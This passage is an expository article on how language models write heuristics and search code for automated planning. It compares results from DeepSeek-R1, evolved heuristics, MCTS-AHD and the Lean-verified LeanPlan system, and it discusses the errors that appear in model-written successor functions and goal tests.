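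They sent the same prompt to the model 25 times per domain, tried all the resulting heuristics on training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. They used greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest heuristic value and ignores the cost so far, so it finds valid plans but not necessarily short ones.

The test used 720 tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 30 minutes per task. Heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1 solved 373 tasks in a simple Python planner, and the widely used FF heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. The best traditional heuristic in Fast Downward, an optimised C++ planner, solved 324, and a heuristic trained on each domain by machine learning solved 371.

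R1's lead over the traditional heuristics comes from two domains. Its heuristics solved 66 Blocksworld tasks and 70 Spanner tasks, compared with 44 and 30 for the traditional heuristic that did best overall. On the other six domains combined, that heuristic solved 250 tasks and R1's solved 237. R1 did particularly badly on Floortile, solving 4 tasks compared with 14.

R1's Blocksworld heuristic is simple. For every misplaced block it adds 1, plus 2 for each block on top of it. In the three-block problem, where C starts on A, this gives the three opening moves the following scores, if "misplaced" means not on the block that the goal names:

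| First move | R1's heuristic | Moves actually remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 4 | 3 |
| B onto C | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are not exact, but the order is right, unlike that of the earlier evaluator that counted goal conditions.

The results also depend on which model writes the heuristics. Gemini 2.0 Flash's heuristics solved 296 tasks, and those from a small model distilled from R1 solved 214, fewer than FF. Almost two thirds of the small model's programs crashed on every training task, compared with 8.5% of R1's. The automatic selection removes such programs at little cost, since all 200 R1 heuristics together cost about $6.

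### Hierarchical planning

In hierarchical planning, the planner starts with a high-level task, such as delivering a crate, and breaks it down with a library of methods until only basic actions remain. A heuristic for this search has to estimate how much work the unfinished tasks require.

*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 180 problems from seven domains. With the model and search algorithm for each domain fixed in advance, the generated heuristics solved 143 problems. Two standard heuristics in the same planner solved 132 and 130. The best version of PANDA, the leading planner for such problems, solved 153.

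The paper also reports 155, but that requires choosing the best of five models for each problem after seeing the results. Even the 143 involves some hindsight, because it uses the chosen model's best heuristic for each problem. A user would have to run several heuristics side by side to match it.

Of 928 candidate programs, 365 failed a basic check and never reached the tests, mostly because they expected an argument that the planner doesn't pass. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced working heuristics for only one of the six domains they attempted. These mistakes have little to do with planning, and Meneguzzi and colleagues deliberately didn't adjust the prompt after seeing them. A user could probably fix many of them by returning the error message to the model.

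### One heuristic for every domain

*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) used an evolutionary search to look for heuristics that work in any domain, so that a new domain needs no new code. In each round, a language model rewrites an existing heuristic in C++, and the search program tests the new version on 100 training tasks and decides whether to keep it. A run had 320 rounds and cost about $16 to $33, depending on how much the models reasoned.

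On 720 tasks from domains not used during evolution, the best evolved heuristic solved 368, and the best of 19 existing heuristics solved 352. Some of this modest lead may be luck, because the evolved heuristic was the one from 18 runs that scored highest on these same tasks. The 18 runs cost about $440 in total, which is the relevant figure if it takes that many to get a good result.

Like a search over plans, this search over programs can get stuck in a local optimum. If it keeps only the highest-scoring heuristics, it soon holds many variants of one idea and discards different ideas that need several changes before they work well.

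To prevent this, Gestrin and Seipp sorted the heuristics into a 4 by 4 grid by speed and by how well they guide the search. A new heuristic can replace only the one in its own cell, so a slow but accurate heuristic can survive alongside a fast, crude one. Three grids evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange their best heuristics.

The starting point also mattered. Half the runs started from FF and half from a "blind" heuristic that gives no guidance. Three of the nine blind runs ended with higher training scores than every run that started from FF, although the blind runs also varied more. The best heuristic from a blind start was a version of FF, which the models had evidently memorized, with extra penalties. With nine runs from each start, the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a strong starting point can confine the search to small improvements.

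MCTS-AHD, which Zheng, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses Monte Carlo tree search for the same purpose. Each node of the tree is a complete heuristic program, and its children are new versions the model derives from it. The method does not delete programs for scoring badly. It uses a UCT-style rule to choose which program to develop next, with an exploration term that shrinks during the run.

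As in the earlier UCT example, an option with a lower score but few visits still gets explored, whereas a method that kept only the leader would have deleted it. Zheng, Xie and colleagues report finding better heuristics than evolutionary methods did for NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman and knapsack problems. These programs are still heuristics, so they find good solutions quickly but don't guarantee the best ones.

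### Proving that a heuristic is admissible

None of the heuristics above guarantees a shortest plan. A* needs an admissible heuristic for that, meaning one that never overestimates, and tests on examples can't establish this for larger tasks. *LeanPlan* (October 2026) has the model write the heuristic and a proof in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. A small, trusted part of Lean then checks the proof.

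The proof must show that the heuristic is zero at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Each step of a plan then lowers the heuristic by at most that step's cost, and the heuristic reaches zero at the goal, so its value at the start can't exceed the cost of the whole plan.

For Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers, the model wrote

h = 2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (other floors the lift must visit)

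A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while one already aboard only needs to leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger aboard, another is waiting on floor 3, and both want floor 4. Then h is 5, with 2 for the waiting passenger, 1 for the passenger aboard, and 2 for the floors the lift must reach. This equals the number of actions needed: move to floor 3, board the waiting passenger, move to floor 4, and let the two passengers out one at a time. Each action lowers h by at most 1, because a move reaches only one required floor, and boarding or leaving lowers only the passenger terms, by 1.

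The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a heuristic and a valid proof for each of the 13 domains in the test. It revised its code repeatedly, using Lean's error messages and results on training tasks. This took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain.

The comparison was with Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans, with five minutes per task:

| Tasks | Number | *LeanPlan* | Scorpion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
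| Ten competition domains | 900 | 281 | 221 |
| Same, without Spanner | 810 | 209 | 191 |
| Three new domains | 270 | 67 | 51 |

The three new domains had never been public, so they can't have been in any public data the model was trained on. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten competition domains and one of the new ones.

The proofs don't slow the search, because the program never executes them. But the planner around them is also written in Lean, with machine-checked search code, and this makes it slower. When both planners searched without a heuristic, *LeanPlan* took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion on the competition tasks that both solved. *LeanPlan* solved 162 tasks and Scorpion solved 166. The better heuristics more than made up for this difference.

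Even so, *LeanPlan* solved fewer than a third of the competition tasks, including only 20 of the 90 in Blocksworld. Proving that a plan is the shortest still takes a lot of computation, whether a person or a model writes the heuristic, for the reasons Helmert and Röger gave.

### Blind spots in the code

Having the model write the search program once removes its errors from individual steps, but the program can contain the same errors. Their effect depends on which part of the program is wrong.

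| Error | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The successor function leaves out a legal action | The search may miss the best plan, or every plan |
| The successor function allows an illegal action | The search may return a plan that doesn't work |
| The goal test accepts too much or too little | The search stops too early, or rejects a correct solution |
| The heuristic is inaccurate | The search takes longer, and the plan may be longer than necessary |
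| The heuristic wrongly marks a state as hopeless | The search may discard the only route to the goal |

Katz and colleagues' example code for the Game of 24 contains a small error of the third kind. Its goal test checks whether the remaining number equals 24 exactly. The only solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3). Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the fractions and gives 23.99999999999999, so the test rejects it.

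All five versions of the code reported one of the 1,362 problems as unsolvable, and the paper counts that as a correct answer. But exactly 1,362 combinations of the numbers from 1 to 13 are solvable, which is also the size of the set, so the "unsolvable" problem may well be solvable. If a faulty goal test rejects a valid solution, even an exhaustive search will report the problem as unsolvable. Doing the arithmetic in exact fractions would fix this.

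Passing the tests doesn't rule out such errors. In one AutoToS run without the plausibility check, Llama 3.1 70B wrote Sokoban code that checked for walls but not for other stones, so the player could push one stone onto another. The code passed its unit tests but solved none of the problems correctly. In Blocksworld, several models wrote code that let the robot arm pick up a block while it was already holding one, which made the first block disappear.

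Errors in a heuristic do less damage, because a search with a closed list still finds a valid plan if one exists. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* for greedy best-first search with model-written heuristics, provided the PDDL description is correct and there are finitely many states. The program must also replace any infinite estimate with a large number, so that the search postpones a state wrongly marked as a dead end instead of discarding it.

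The heuristic can still prefer the wrong move, particularly where the problem is hard. In the earlier deadlock, A is on B on C and D is on E, and the goal is A on E on B and D on C. The shortest plan starts by moving A to the table. R1's Blocksworld rule gives a score of 5 after moving A and 3 after moving D, so greedy search, which picks the lower score, starts with D. Adding "B on the table" to the goal only makes the two moves tie.

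Choices like this make Blocksworld NP-hard, and the rule makes the same mistake every time. But anyone can read the rule, find a case where it fails and correct it for all future tasks. An error a model makes during a search is harder to find and may recur in the next call.

### What the model can't put into code

The approach needs a problem whose rules someone can state, in PDDL or another language. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) described problems in Rust, a general-purpose programming language, and had models write heuristics from that code. This let them include a version of Pac-Man and a puzzle about prime numbers, both hard to express in PDDL.

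On 360 competition problems with numerical quantities, their best configuration solved 247, compared with 217 for the best single planner. A combination of six existing heuristics solved 295, but those six were chosen using results from the same problems. When the system used the first heuristic from GPT-4.1 that compiled, it solved 207, so it had to try several candidates to beat the best single planner.

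Tuisov and colleagues translated the rules into Rust by hand because they considered current models too unreliable for that step. Thought of Search and AutoToS had models write this part, but for small, familiar puzzles that can be checked thoroughly. For a new problem, a mistake in the successor function makes every plan unreliable, including plans that a proved heuristic guarantees are shortest. *LeanPlan*'s guarantee also applies only to the PDDL description. If that description leaves out a road closure, the planner can return a route that uses the closed road.

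The description can also contain errors that people overlook. *LeanPlan* checks the assumptions behind each proof before it searches, and these checks exposed an error in one of the competition's training tasks. In a domain where robots paint floor tiles, the task file listed a tile as empty although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move onto the same tile.

Open-ended tasks, such as a conversation with a customer, have no successor function for the model to write. The model can still help with the search, but it has to propose and judge the steps itself, so the cost grows with every state it examines.
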